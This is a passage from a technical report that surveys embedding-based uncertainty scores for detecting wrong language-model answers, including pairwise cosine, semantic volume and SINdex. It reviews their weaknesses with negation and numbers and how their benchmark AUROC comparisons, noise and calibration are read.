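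u(i) = E(y(i)) / ‖E(y(i))‖,

where E is the encoder and y(i) is the i-th answer. Every answer then lies on a sphere of radius 1, and only its direction matters. For such unit vectors, cosine similarity is the dot product, and the squared straight-line distance between two answers is 2 − 2 cos.

The simplest score is 1 minus the mean cosine similarity over all pairs of the M answers:

U = 1 − c, with c = (2 / (M(M − 1))) Σ u(i)·u(j),

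where the sum runs over each pair once.

In the Eiffel Tower example, three of the five answers were 1889, one was 1887 and one was 1899. Suppose, for illustration, that the answers are worded differently, and that two answers with the same year have a cosine of 0.95 while two with different years have a cosine of 0.90. Three of the ten pairs share a year and seven don't, so the mean cosine is 0.915 and the score is 0.085.

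If all five answers gave 1889 and every pair had a cosine of 0.95, the score would be 0.05. The two answers that contradict the other three raise it by only 0.035, and even five different years would raise it only to 0.10. This narrow range doesn't by itself harm the ranking, since AUROC depends only on order. But a change of wording can easily shift a cosine by 0.05, and the score can't distinguish that shift from a change of fact.

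*CheckEmbed* (Besta, Paleari and colleagues, 2024) applies the pairwise approach to whole passages. It encodes each sampled passage once, puts the cosines of all pairs in a table, and reduces that to one number with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Earlier methods compared single words or sentences because older encoders handled long texts badly, and Besta and colleagues argue that newer encoders make this unnecessary.

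### The distance from the average answer

Another way to measure spread is to average the vectors and see how far each answer lies from the result, the centroid ū. For unit vectors, the mean squared distance from the centroid is

(1/M) Σ ‖u(i) − ū‖² = (1/M) Σ (1 − 2 u(i)·ū + ‖ū‖²) = 1 − ‖ū‖²,

because the average of u(i)·ū is ‖ū‖². The squared length of the centroid is the sum of all M² dot products divided by M². M of those products compare an answer with itself and equal 1, and the other M(M − 1) average c. Therefore

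1 − ‖ū‖² = 1 − (M + M(M − 1)c)/M² = ((M − 1)/M)(1 − c).

The mean squared distance from the centroid is thus the pairwise score times (M − 1)/M, where M is the number of samples. In the example, which has five samples, it is 0.8 × 0.085 = 0.068. If every question has the same number of samples, the two measures rank the questions identically and have the same AUROC. Otherwise the rankings can differ, because the same pairwise score of 0.085 would give 0.077 with ten samples.

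Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2025), in *Distance Is All You Need*, add up the distances without squaring them. Their radial dispersion score is

RDS = Σ ‖u(i) − ū‖₁,

where the subscript 1 means that the distance is the sum of the absolute differences in each coordinate. Unlike the straight-line distance, this one depends on the direction of the coordinate axes. A gap of length 1 along one axis counts as 1, but the same gap split equally between two axes counts as 1.41. The cosines alone therefore don't determine the score. With straight-line distances, they do: each 1889 answer in the example is 0.23 from the centroid and the other two are each 0.30 from it, for a total of 1.29. An answer's own distance can also serve as its uncertainty, and here it correctly favors 1889.

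Nguyen, Gupta and Le tested the scores on four open models from 2024 and four sets of science and mathematics questions, with ten samples per question. The average AUROC was 0.776 for the mean squared distance, 0.782 for the straight-line version of radial dispersion and 0.789 for the version above. By the derivation, the plain pairwise score also has an AUROC of 0.776, so the version above scored 0.013 higher.

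They attribute the small gain partly to answers that point in opposite directions, but it probably has another cause. Opposing answers move the centroid toward zero, and the mean squared distance approaches its maximum of 1, after which it can't increase with further disagreement. But for ten answers, a centroid at zero requires an average pairwise cosine of −0.11, which seems unlikely for answers to one question that share a topic and many words. And once the centroid is at zero, their own score depends only on how each vector lines up with the axes, and no longer on the angles between the answers.

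### Volumes

A set of vectors also spans a volume, which grows as the vectors spread apart. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Volume*, put the unit vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix V and compute

log det(VᵀV + εI), with ε = 10⁻¹⁰.

VᵀV is the Gram matrix, the table of all cosines with 1s on the diagonal. Its determinant is the squared volume of the parallelepiped (a slanted box) that has the vectors as its edges. If two vectors nearly coincide, the box is almost flat. The logarithm connects the score to entropy because the entropy of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud of points is a constant plus half the log-determinant of its covariance matrix. Before computing the volume, Li, Yu and colleagues use principal component analysis (PCA) to project the vectors onto fewer dimensions, keeping the directions in which the data vary most.

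Without the projection, the example has a determinant of 0.00016 and a score of −8.7. Five differently worded answers that all gave 1889 would score −10.4, and five answers that each gave a different year would score −7.7.

The small term ε avoids taking the logarithm of zero when two answers are identical. It largely determines the score when answers repeat word for word, although Li, Yu and colleagues describe it as a device for numerical stability that doesn't affect the measurement. If the three 1889 answers were identical strings and all other cosines stayed at 0.90, the score would fall from −8.7 to −48.5, far below the −10.4 for five differently worded answers that all agree. Each exact repeat lowers the score by about 20, so among questions with short answers the score may do little more than count distinct wordings.

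The same formula can measure whether a question is ambiguous. Li, Yu and colleagues had a language model write 20 versions of each question and computed the volume of the versions instead of the answers. If a question has several readings, its versions should be farther apart.

Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Uncertainty for Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLMs*, measure a different shape. After normalizing the embeddings and applying PCA, they use archetypal analysis, which looks for a few extreme points, or archetypes, such that mixtures of them reproduce all the answers as closely as possible. Each archetype must itself be a mixture of the answers. The score is the log-volume of the region the archetypes enclose, divided by its number of dimensions:

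H = (1/d) log(Vol + ε).

With K archetypes, the region normally has m = K − 1 dimensions. Its volume is √det(EᵀE)/m!, where the columns of E are the edges from one archetype to each of the others. If the five Eiffel Tower answers are the archetypes, the volume is 0.00055 and the score is −1.88.

Phillips and colleagues prove that no distribution confined to this region can have an entropy above the region's log-volume. They also prove that the box with the same edges is m! times larger (24 times with five archetypes), so it gives a looser bound. This factor is the same for every question when the number of archetypes is fixed, so the tighter bound doesn't by itself improve the ranking.

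An upper bound can also be far from the actual entropy, because the region's volume depends on where the outermost answers lie and not on how many lie there. One stray answer among a hundred can enlarge the region as much as thirty answers in the same place would.

To score individual answers, Phillips and colleagues combine three measures of how unusual an answer is within its batch into a score called Geometric Suspicion. They return the answer with the lowest score. This can replace an unusual wrong answer with a typical right one, but it can also discard a right answer that the model gives only rarely.

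The choice between dispersion and volume seems to matter little. In *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026) tested both on questions about sound, images and combinations of the two. They drew six answers per question from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and from MiniCPM-o 4.5, an open model. They used the mean straight-line distance for radial dispersion, and subtracted the average vector before computing the semantic volume. In each of eight combinations of model and question type, the AUROCs of the two scores differed by at most 0.016. AUROC varied much more between combinations, from about 0.50 for some of MiniCPM's answers to questions with both sound and images to 0.72 for its answers to audio questions.

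### Entropy over clusters of embeddings

Embeddings can also replace the NLI classifier inside semantic entropy, with clusters made up of nearby vectors.

Abdaljalil, Kurban and colleagues (2025), in *SINdex*, join each answer to its question before encoding it. At first every answer is its own cluster. The procedure repeatedly merges the two closest clusters, measuring closeness by the average cosine distance between their members, and stops when no two clusters are within 0.05 of each other. It then multiplies each cluster's share of the answers, p(k), by the average cosine between the cluster's members:

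SINdex = −Σ p′(k) log p′(k), with p′(k) = p(k) × mean cosine in cluster k.

In the example, the three 1889 answers are exactly 0.05 apart and merge, while the other two each form their own cluster. The mean cosine is undefined for a cluster of one, so we take it as 1. The adjusted shares are 0.57, 0.2 and 0.2, and the score is 0.96, close to the semantic entropy of 0.95. However, if the same-year cosines were 0.94 instead of 0.95, no answers would merge and the score would rise to 1.61, the same as for five different years.

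The adjustment should make loose clusters count as more uncertain. But it can lower the entropy because the adjusted shares no longer add up to 1, although Abdaljalil and colleagues state that it never does. For example, if ten answers form five pairs, each with a mean cosine of 0.95, the adjustment lowers the entropy from 1.61 to 1.58, a small error because the clusters are tight.

SINdex had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.94 on Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models from 2023, but these results need more caution because the same small encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, was used both to cluster the answers and to judge whether they were correct. An answer counted as correct only if its cosine similarity with the reference answer exceeded 0.95. If the encoder places 1887 next to 1889, the score doesn't reflect the disagreement and a wrong answer is labeled correct, so the AUROC can't reveal the mistake.

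Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, use a more elaborate clustering procedure. They also add the question to each answer, and encode the text with SimCSE, an encoder trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together. They then use K-medoids to divide the answers into K groups, each represented by one of its members, the medoid. They try several values of K and reject any division in which a group's members lie too far from their medoid on average. Among the remaining divisions, they favor compact, well-separated groups and avoid adding groups that bring little improvement.

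As described, the procedure puts all answers into one cluster only when their embeddings are practically identical. Otherwise it starts from K = 2 clusters. Five answers that all give 1889 in different wording would therefore form at least two clusters and have an entropy above zero.

Embedding Semantic Entropy needs token probabilities as well as the text of the answers. It uses the probabilities to weight its clusters, as OATML's probability-weighted version does, but without adjusting for length. Raveendran and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the method less suitable for models that return only text. Counting the answers in each cluster would give a score that needs only text, but their published results are for the weighted version.

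Those results cover four open models (Falcon-7B, two versions of Llama 2 and Gemma-7B) on five question datasets. Embedding Semantic Entropy had the best or equal best AUROC in 15 of the 20 model and dataset combinations, but its average lead over NLI-based semantic entropy was only 0.005. Its largest lead was 0.023 and its largest deficit was 0.014, while the reported standard deviations were between 0.02 and 0.04. Raveendran and colleagues also used labeled answers to choose two clustering settings separately for each combination, which may explain such a small lead. The results support their more modest conclusion that embeddings can replace the classifier without much loss.

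A score can use a kernel instead of clusters. *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* (2026) keeps the heat kernel and von Neumann entropy of kernel language entropy, but computes the weights between answers from their embedding distance instead of NLI probabilities.

The table compares the scores on the illustrative cosines, without PCA and with the five answers as archetypes.

| Score | Five wordings of 1889 (all pairs 0.95) | 1889 three times, 1887, 1899 | Five different years (all pairs 0.90) |
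|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minus mean cosine | 0.05 | 0.085 | 0.10 |
| Mean squared distance from centroid | 0.04 | 0.068 | 0.08 |
| Radial dispersion, straight-line version | 1.00 | 1.29 | 1.41 |
| Semantic volume | −10.4 | −8.7 | −7.7 |
| Geometric volume | −2.09 | −1.88 | −1.74 |
| SINdex | 0.05 | 0.96 | 1.61 |

All six rise with disagreement here, but only because the assumed cosines are lower for different years than for different wordings.

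### The case for embeddings

The clearest advantage of embedding distance is that it takes less computation, since the encoder runs only once per answer. Each pair of answers still needs a cosine, but that is a single dot product. Abdaljalil and colleagues measured a 60-fold speedup over NLI clustering with 200 answers per question. The speedup matters less with five or ten answers, since generating them with a large model probably takes most of the computation.

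Embeddings also avoid the strict two-way entailment test, which can put compatible answers in separate clusters. Abdaljalil and colleagues give six example answers to the question of which planet is third from the sun. Three name Earth, including "I think it could be Earth", two name Saturn and one names Mars. Their method found these three groups, but NLI clustering produced five. One of the Saturn answers added that the planet was not Earth, which the other Saturn answer doesn't entail.

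Distances are also graded, so they can carry information that a count of matching answers lacks. Ghinassi and colleagues tested this by comparing only questions on which the most common answer had the same share of the six samples. The share itself can't rank such questions, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. On Gemini's answers to audio questions, radial dispersion and semantic volume both reached about 0.75. The advantage was much smaller when averaged over question types, with AUROCs of about 0.58 for Gemini and between 0.54 and 0.56 for MiniCPM.

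Finally, a person can inspect the result. Besta and colleagues display the table of cosines as a heatmap, in which an outlying answer appears as a pale or dark stripe, depending on the color scale. With K-medoids, each group is represented by an actual answer, so a reviewer can read one answer per group to see how the model's answers differed. Inspection shows which answers the method grouped, but not why the encoder placed them close together.

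### Why incompatible answers can lie close together

Encoders can place texts with opposite meanings close together. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) traces this to the "distributional hypothesis", the idea that words used in similar contexts have similar meanings. "Hot" and "cold" occur in similar contexts, so an encoder that learns from context tends to place them close together. The paper notes that "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" also have a high cosine similarity.

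For search, this is often harmless or even useful. Someone searching for whether a drug is safe probably wants both pages that call it safe and pages that call it dangerous. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) distinguishes this kind of relevance from the stricter requirement that two texts express the same proposition. An uncertainty score needs the stricter kind of match. Negation, swapped roles ("the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog") and a modifier attached to the wrong noun all change the proposition without changing the topic.

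In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) measured how often encoders place a sentence with an altered meaning at least as close to the original as a paraphrase. Their program turns a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, makes one change to the graph, and writes a new sentence from it. For example, "The snake bites the tiger" becomes "The tiger bites the snake", while a true paraphrase might be "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent". They tested 29 encoders on about 13,000 sets, each containing an original sentence, a paraphrase and an altered version. The encoders made the error on 29% of negations, 31% of antonym replacements and 21% of role swaps.

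Negation may since have become less of a problem. *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 14 encoders could match sentences in more than 275 languages to their correct English translations rather than to altered ones. Negation was the easiest change to detect, role swaps and antonyms were harder, and no encoder was perfect. The two studies alone can't establish a trend, because the earlier one compared English sentences and *ALEE* compared sentences across languages. *ALEE* also found that accuracy fell by about 15% when single sentences were replaced by paragraphs in which only one sentence had changed. A long answer with one wrong fact is therefore especially likely to look like a match.

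Encoders do worse with numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 encoders questions such as which stocks have a price-to-earnings ratio above 200, each with two answers that differed only in the number, such as 220 and 180. An encoder was right if it placed the correct answer closer to the question. Accuracy averaged 54% overall and 50% for four-digit whole numbers, which is no better than guessing. The same problem may affect years, which are also four-digit numbers, but the test excluded dates.

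This test demands more of an encoder than an uncertainty score does. To pass it, the encoder must represent that 220 exceeds 200. For an uncertainty score, it only has to place 220 and 180 farther apart than two wordings of 220.

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audits software that uses a cosine threshold to decide whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing. One such system approved all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, with cosines between 0.83 and 0.9997. One of these rewrites changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and had a cosine of 0.96. Faithful rewrites had cosines in almost the same range, between 0.87 and 0.99. When the change was to a quantity, the faithful rewrite was usually farther from the original than the version with the wrong quantity, so distance had AUROCs of only 0.16 and 0.07 on two sets of examples.

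Frias attributes this to word overlap. Reversing an instruction often means changing one word, while restating it faithfully replaces most of the words. In his examples, a reversed sentence shared about 72% of its combined vocabulary with the original, and a full restatement only 6%. When he compared reversals and paraphrases with equal overlap, the two best encoders separated them with AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.90. Embeddings therefore contain information about contradiction, but differences in wording can obscure it. The tests used only ten pairs per condition, all from a single project.

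Embeddings can be further apart for paraphrases of one answer than for different answers. Suppose a model gives five different years, always in the sentence "The Eiffel Tower opened in ...". The cosines might all be 0.95, for a pairwise score of 0.05. If another model answers 1889 every time but phrases it in five unrelated ways, the cosines might be 0.90 and the score 0.10. The score would then be twice as high for the model whose answers agree.

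Besta and colleagues report a more favorable result for whole passages. They compared pairs of passages that looked alike but differed greatly in meaning with pairs that looked different but meant the same, and the cosines of the two groups barely overlapped. This doesn't contradict Frias, because passages with very different content are easier to tell apart than sentences that differ in one word or number.

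Embedding scores can work on numerical questions. Nguyen, Gupta and Le found AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.95 for radial dispersion on two sets of arithmetic problems. This is probably because a model that is sure of a short numerical answer repeats it word for word. Identical strings have a distance of zero, so the encoder only needs to give different answers different embeddings. The share of the most common answer did about as well on these problems, with AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.94.

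### The encoder and the text it receives

Since the formulas behave so similarly, the choice of encoder can matter more. In tests by Li, Michail and colleagues, the best encoder averaged 0.87 and the worst 0.50 on a measure that combines AUROC with the rate of correct choices. General rankings of encoders predicted these scores poorly. The encoder that ranked highest on MTEB, a widely used benchmark for search, clustering and similar tasks, came 20th of 29.

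A larger encoder doesn't reliably help either. Nguyen, Gupta and Le replaced their default encoder, which produces 384 numbers per text, with encoders that produce 768 and 1,024. On difficult science questions, the AUROC fell by 1.4 to 2.1 percentage points. Abdaljalil and colleagues found that the small MiniLM encoder beat three alternatives, but they had also used MiniLM to label answers as correct or incorrect, which gave it an advantage.

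Results may differ for long passages. Besta and colleagues tested six encoders on 238 generated biographies whose sentences people had checked for accuracy. The correlation between the cosine-based score and the passages' accuracy ranged from 0.67 to 0.74, depending on the encoder. The best encoder had about 7 billion parameters, while one with 400 million reached 0.69.

Adding the question to each answer supplies context, but it also tends to reduce the distances between embeddings, because every input then contains the same text. As a rough model, suppose that an embedding is the sum of a question vector of length 3 and an answer vector of length 1, at right angles to each other. Two answers whose own vectors have a cosine of 0 then have combined embeddings with a cosine of 0.9. Real encoders don't simply add the parts, but a long question with a one-word answer should push the cosines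 toward 1 in a similar way. A threshold such as 0.95 therefore applies only to the encoder and input format it was set for, and a user who changes either needs to set it again.

Training an encoder specifically on facts is a more direct remedy. *Focus On Facts* (2026) describes a small encoder trained to place texts with the same content close together, even when their styles differ, and to move texts apart when a fact changes. It handles style better, but texts that share names and technical terms can still score as similar when one of them misstates how the named things are related. Omissions also lower the similarity score, so a short correct answer may look different from a longer correct one. Many unrelated texts still get high cosine similarities, so the order of the scores is more informative than their size.

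## Benchmark comparisons of the scores

In 2024 OATML published its main tests of semantic entropy in *Nature*. The group tested six open models (versions of LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral with 7 to 70 billion parameters) on five sets of questions, which covered trivia, Wikipedia passages, biomedicine, web searches and arithmetic. The models answered in single sentences, and the group computed semantic entropy from ten samples per question. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and question set.

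The three baselines did worse than semantic entropy. Entropy over individual wordings had an AUROC of 0.691, a classifier trained on hidden states had 0.687, and P(True), which shows the model several of its own answers and reads off the probability it assigns to one of them being true, had 0.698. All three need more than the model's text, so these tests showed that grouping answers by meaning helps, but they didn't show that semantic entropy beats other text-only scores.

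In 2025, Bouchard and Chauhan compared text-only scores on two models that were already old, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. They took 1,000 questions from each of six benchmarks and drew 15 samples per question in addition to the original answer. Scores based on NLI usually performed best. On Gemini's answers, semantic entropy had the highest F1 of the text-only sampling scores on four benchmarks, and non-contradiction had the highest on the other two. F1 combines precision and recall at a chosen threshold. The ranking of the other scores varied a lot between benchmarks. Cosine similarity, for example, did very well on a set of multiple-choice science questions but poorly on PopQA, which has free-text answers. Asking a model whether an answer was correct hardly worked on some benchmarks. On arithmetic problems, the best such judge had an AUROC of 0.51, compared with 0.88 for semantic entropy.

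### Twenty-four methods on newer models

Wang and Zhang ran their 24 methods on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. Three of their question sets had open answers: TriviaQA (trivia questions), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and CoQA (conversational questions about a passage). They used 500 questions from each. The models reasoned step by step before answering, and GPT-5.1 graded the answers against reference answers.

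The eleven sampling scores all rated the same answers, which came from a separate run at temperature 0.1, so differences between these scores can't come from differences in the answers. Nine used five samples at temperature 1. The other two, SPUQ and inverse entropy, used one answer to the original question and one to each of four rewordings. The table also includes a method that prompts the model for its confidence five times. Averages cover the 12 combinations of model and open question set.

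| Method | Average AUROC | AUROC, GPT-5-mini on CoQA | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, five samples | 0.825 | 0.727 | 0.086 |
| SelfCheckGPT (NLI version) | 0.783 | 0.736 | 0.151 |
| Degree | 0.782 | 0.717 | 0.135 |
| Kernel entropy | 0.781 | 0.714 | 0.133 |
| Nearest-neighbor entropy | 0.781 | 0.713 | 0.160 |
| Eigenvalue | 0.776 | 0.696 | 0.175 |
| SPUQ | 0.776 | 0.716 | 0.145 |
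| Eccentricity | 0.772 | 0.730 | 0.163 |
| SINdex | 0.771 | 0.747 | 0.203 |
| 1 minus mean cosine | 0.765 | 0.763 | 0.208 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.761 | 0.693 | 0.156 |
| Inverse entropy | 0.756 | 0.717 | 0.120 |

Wang and Zhang conclude that NLI generally works better than embeddings, possibly because correctness often depends on details such as names and dates. The four best sampling scores all use NLI, but so does semantic entropy, which scored slightly below the pairwise cosine. The formula therefore matters as well as the comparison tool. With five samples, semantic entropy can take only seven values, so it produces many ties. The four best scores use the classifier's probabilities directly and can separate questions that semantic entropy leaves tied.

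Stated confidence did better than any of the sampling scores, but only when the researchers asked the model repeatedly. In the version shown in the table, the model lists several candidate answers and a "none of the above" option, with probabilities that must add up to 1. The researchers collected five such responses, grouped the answers by meaning, averaged the confidence within each group, and took the answer from the group with the highest average. Stated confidence from a single response had an average AUROC of 0.771. SteerConf, which asks the same question with prompts ranging from very cautious to very confident, reached 0.826.

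These figures are not strictly comparable with those of the sampling scores, because averaging the confidences also changes which answer the system gives, though accuracy hardly changed (70.5% compared with 69.6%). The lead over SelfCheckGPT also varied widely. Three of the 12 combinations, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini on TriviaQA, accounted for more than two thirds of the total advantage, and SelfCheckGPT was ahead in four others.

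The good results for stated confidence contrast with the poor results for judges in Bouchard and Chauhan's tests. Newer models may be better at assessing themselves, and comparing rival answers is also a different task from judging a single answer. Very small models still seem to do badly at stating their confidence. On TriviaQA, Ou and colleagues found an AUROC of only 0.577 for the stated confidence of Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 0.699 for the degree score.

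The gap between semantic entropy and stated confidence was much wider on multiple-choice questions. Wang and Zhang tested both on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit false answers. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.692. Asking the model five times for its two most likely options and its confidence in each gave 0.848, and a method that first has the model argue for each option in turn gave 0.858. Semantic entropy depends only on which options the model chose, while the other two methods make the model compare the options directly.

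### Which gaps exceed the noise

The sampling scores rank very differently with GPT-5-mini on CoQA. Pairwise cosine, third from last on average, comes first with 0.763, and semantic entropy comes last with 0.693. But GPT-5-mini answers about 95% of the 500 questions correctly, so the comparison includes only about 25 errors.

Each error appears in 1/25 of the pairs used to compute the AUROC, so moving one error from the bottom of the ranking to the top changes the AUROC by 0.04. Moving two errors this way would change it by more than the 0.070 gap between the two scores.

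With 25 errors and 475 right answers, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.057, using a standard approximation. Both scores rate the same answers, so some of the noise cancels when they are compared. The standard error of their difference is also about 0.057 if the two estimates have a correlation of 0.5, but falls to 0.036 if the correlation is 0.8. The gap is therefore 1.2 to 1.9 standard errors, which is weak evidence, especially for a result picked out of a large table because it looked unusual.

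The same model gets about 40% of HotpotQA questions wrong, which gives nearly 200 errors and a standard error of about 0.022. The precision of a comparison therefore depends on having enough wrong answers and enough right ones, as well as enough questions. When Ou and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B answer school mathematics problems without showing its reasoning, it got nearly all of them wrong. They report an AUROC of 0.457 for the degree score, with a margin of 0.040, compared with a margin of 0.006 on TriviaQA.

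Averaging over the 12 combinations reduces the noise, and the spread of the 12 differences between two scores gives a rough standard error for the average difference. SelfCheckGPT beat semantic entropy in 10 combinations, by an average of 0.022 with a standard error of about 0.005. The degree score beat semantic entropy in 11, by an average of 0.021. These leads are small but fairly well supported. SelfCheckGPT's lead over the pairwise cosine is less certain, at 0.017 with a standard error of 0.008. These standard errors are probably somewhat too small, because the four models answered questions from the same three sets, so the 12 results aren't fully independent.

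The other differences in the table mean very little. SelfCheckGPT and the degree score are 0.001 apart. The pairwise cosine leads semantic entropy by 0.005, but each is ahead in six combinations, and without the result for GPT-5-mini on CoQA, semantic entropy would lead by 0.001.

A real gap between two scores on one model can also be absent on others. SelfCheckGPT and the degree score are practically tied in the tests by Wang and Zhang. For Qwen3-1.7B on TriviaQA, Ou and colleagues found 0.650 for SelfCheckGPT and 0.699 for the degree score, a difference many times their reported margins. They also ranked 16 methods by combining seven measures of ranking, calibration and the trade-off between errors and answers kept, and the degree and eigenvalue scores came first. That ranking used four small Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence of how the scores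 would do on the largest models.

### Long answers

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, by researchers at the health company CVS Health, scores individual sentences and claims in long answers. The researchers asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, for 500 biographies and for facts about 400 topics in science and geography, such as chemical elements and mountains. They drew ten samples for each request, and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded every sentence and claim against the relevant Wikipedia article.

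The simplest way of scoring a claim, averaging the probability that each sampled response entails it, did about as well as any. Its AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.79 on biographies and between 0.67 and 0.72 on the other topics. Methods that build a graph of claims and responses scored at most 0.009 higher, even though they also require extracting claims from every sample and merging the lists.

The entailment score worked better than the non-contradiction score for every model and both sets of requests. For Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the AUROC was 0.79 with entailment and 0.72 with non-contradiction. Only the entailment score penalizes a claim that the other samples leave out. Omission seems to have been useful evidence in these tests, presumably because a model often leaves out a detail that it invented in another response.

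OATML's approach of turning each claim into a question did much worse, with AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.65 on biographies. The researchers attribute this to their claims being small. For example, "Katherine Ryan was an actor" might lead to a question about her profession, but she is also a comedian, writer and presenter, so the model can give different answers that are all correct. OATML used larger units with several such facts, which make it easier to write a question with one right answer. The approach also needs many more model calls. With about 25 claims per response, one question per claim and six answers per question, it takes around 175 extra calls, compared with 11 for the simple entailment score.

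Sentences were harder to score than claims. The best sentence-level AUROC for any model was 0.716, on biographies. A sentence with several claims can be mostly right and still count as wrong, and its single score mixes reliable and unreliable claims. In Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, 72% of claims but only 46% of sentences were correct. The two tests also differ because the researchers left out subjective claims but kept all sentences.

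Scores designed for short answers were also tested on whole biographies. Semantic entropy correlated at only 0.31 to 0.47 with the share of correct claims, depending on the model. Pairwise cosine did slightly better, at 0.37 to 0.56, while averaging the entailment scores of the individual claims gave 0.56 to 0.73. The advantage of averaging claim scores was less consistent on science and geography, where a non-contradiction score for the whole response gave the highest correlation for GPT-4o-mini.

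Differences in wording can also matter when questions have short answers. Wang and Zhang suggest that GPT-5-mini phrases the same answer in more varied ways than the other models, which would weaken scores based on agreement. Semantic entropy averaged 0.717 for GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.769 to 0.779 for the other three models. SPUQ was the best sampling score for GPT-5-mini, averaging 0.769.

### Other languages

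Most of these benchmarks are in English. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) tested four Llama and Mistral models in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. They used about 2,500 questions each on capitals, countries and official languages, plus multiple-choice questions on science and the humanities.

The models' accuracy fell much more than the scores' ranking ability. On questions about capitals, average accuracy fell from 77% in English to about 28% in Bengali, while the AUROC of semantic entropy changed by about 0.10, a fifth as much. Datta and colleagues conclude that methods for detecting errors are relatively robust across languages.

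A change of 0.10 is still large, almost four times the difference between the best and worst sampling scores in Wang and Zhang's English tests. The comparison with accuracy also favors weak scores, because a score whose AUROC is already close to 0.5 in English has little room to fall. A fairer test would compare the AUROCs themselves, separately for each score.

The results also apply only partly to the scores described earlier in this report. In these tests, semantic entropy used embeddings to form the clusters and token probabilities to weight them, and SelfCheckGPT compared words rather than using NLI. The tests did not address whether an NLI classifier recognizes contradictions between Bengali answers.

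### Samples, temperature and grading

The number of samples affects some scores more than others. For the entailment score on claims, using three samples instead of one raised the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.07, while using more than five usually added less than 0.01. In tests with Qwen3-4B, Wang and Zhang found that sampling scores generally improved with more samples, but methods based on stated confidence fluctuated and did not steadily improve. Using more samples could therefore narrow the lead of stated confidence over sampling scores.

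Semantic entropy in particular may need more than five samples to do well, since five answers can form only seven patterns of group sizes, compared with 231 for 16 answers. That may be one reason it did well in the tests by Bouchard and Chauhan, which used 16 answers per question, and poorly in those by Wang and Zhang. The models and questions also differed, so only a test that varies nothing but the number of samples could settle this.

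Temperature can have a similar effect. Suppose a model chooses between two one-token answers with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 1. Five samples then include both answers 41% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become 0.988 and 0.012, and five samples include both only 6% of the time. Many more questions would then tie at a semantic entropy of zero. A cosine score on longer answers could still vary with their wording, which might help or harm its ranking. Neither Wang and Zhang nor the CVS Health researchers varied the sampling temperature for these scores, so their results can't show how much the order depends on it.

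Grading errors matter because AUROC treats the grader's labels as the truth. Let a be the share of answers marked wrong that are actually right, and b the share of answers marked right that are actually wrong. If the grader's mistakes are unrelated to the uncertainty score, then

observed AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5).

Grading mistakes of this kind move every score's AUROC toward 0.5, and the effect is largest when real errors are rare. Suppose a model gets 475 of 500 answers right, and the grader wrongly marks 10 of those as errors. The grader has misjudged only about 2% of the right answers, but 10 of the 35 answers marked wrong are actually right. A true AUROC of 0.80 would then appear as 0.71. Such mistakes could partly explain the low AUROCs on CoQA, which Wang and Zhang attribute to its longer conversations.

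Grading errors could also explain part of the difference in AUROC between sentences and claims. To check their grader, the CVS Health researchers had GPT-4o regrade a sample. For text from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two graders agreed on 91.8% of claims but only 81.5% of sentences. If the original grader was wrong in half of the disagreements, a true AUROC of 0.75 would appear as 0.73 for claims and 0.70 for sentences.

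Labels may also be less reliable in languages other than English. Datta and colleagues counted a factual answer as correct if it contained the reference answer. In a manual check, this rule was right in more than 95% of cases in English and more than 88% in the other languages.

Grading errors that correlate with an uncertainty score can change the ranking of the methods as well as their AUROCs. For instance, if a grader tends to mark correct long answers as wrong, any score that rises with length will look better than it is.

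### From a ranking to a probability

One of the graph methods in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* ranks claims well, but its scores must be rescaled before they can be used as probabilities. The method scores each claim by its PageRank, the share of time that a random walk on the graph spends at that claim. On biographies written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, it had an AUROC of 0.77 and a calibration error of 0.71. The calibration error is high because the scores add up to 1 over all claims and responses, so each score is tiny. A score of 0.01 would mean, if read as a probability, that a claim is almost certainly false, but 72% of the claims were true.

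Pairwise cosine, by contrast, tends to overstate confidence, because answers to the same question usually have a high cosine whether or not they agree. For Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA, it had an AUROC of 0.759 and a calibration error of 0.553. The model was right only about a quarter of the time, so the confidence must have been far too high.

Inverse entropy had the lowest average calibration error of the sampling scores but the lowest AUROC. When GPT-5-mini stated its confidence once for each CoQA question, after reasoning step by step, the calibration error was 0.010 and the AUROC was 0.682. Averaging the stated confidence over five responses raised the AUROC to 0.727 and the calibration error to 0.108. Wang and Zhang suggest that a few inconsistent responses pulled the average confidence below the model's very high accuracy.

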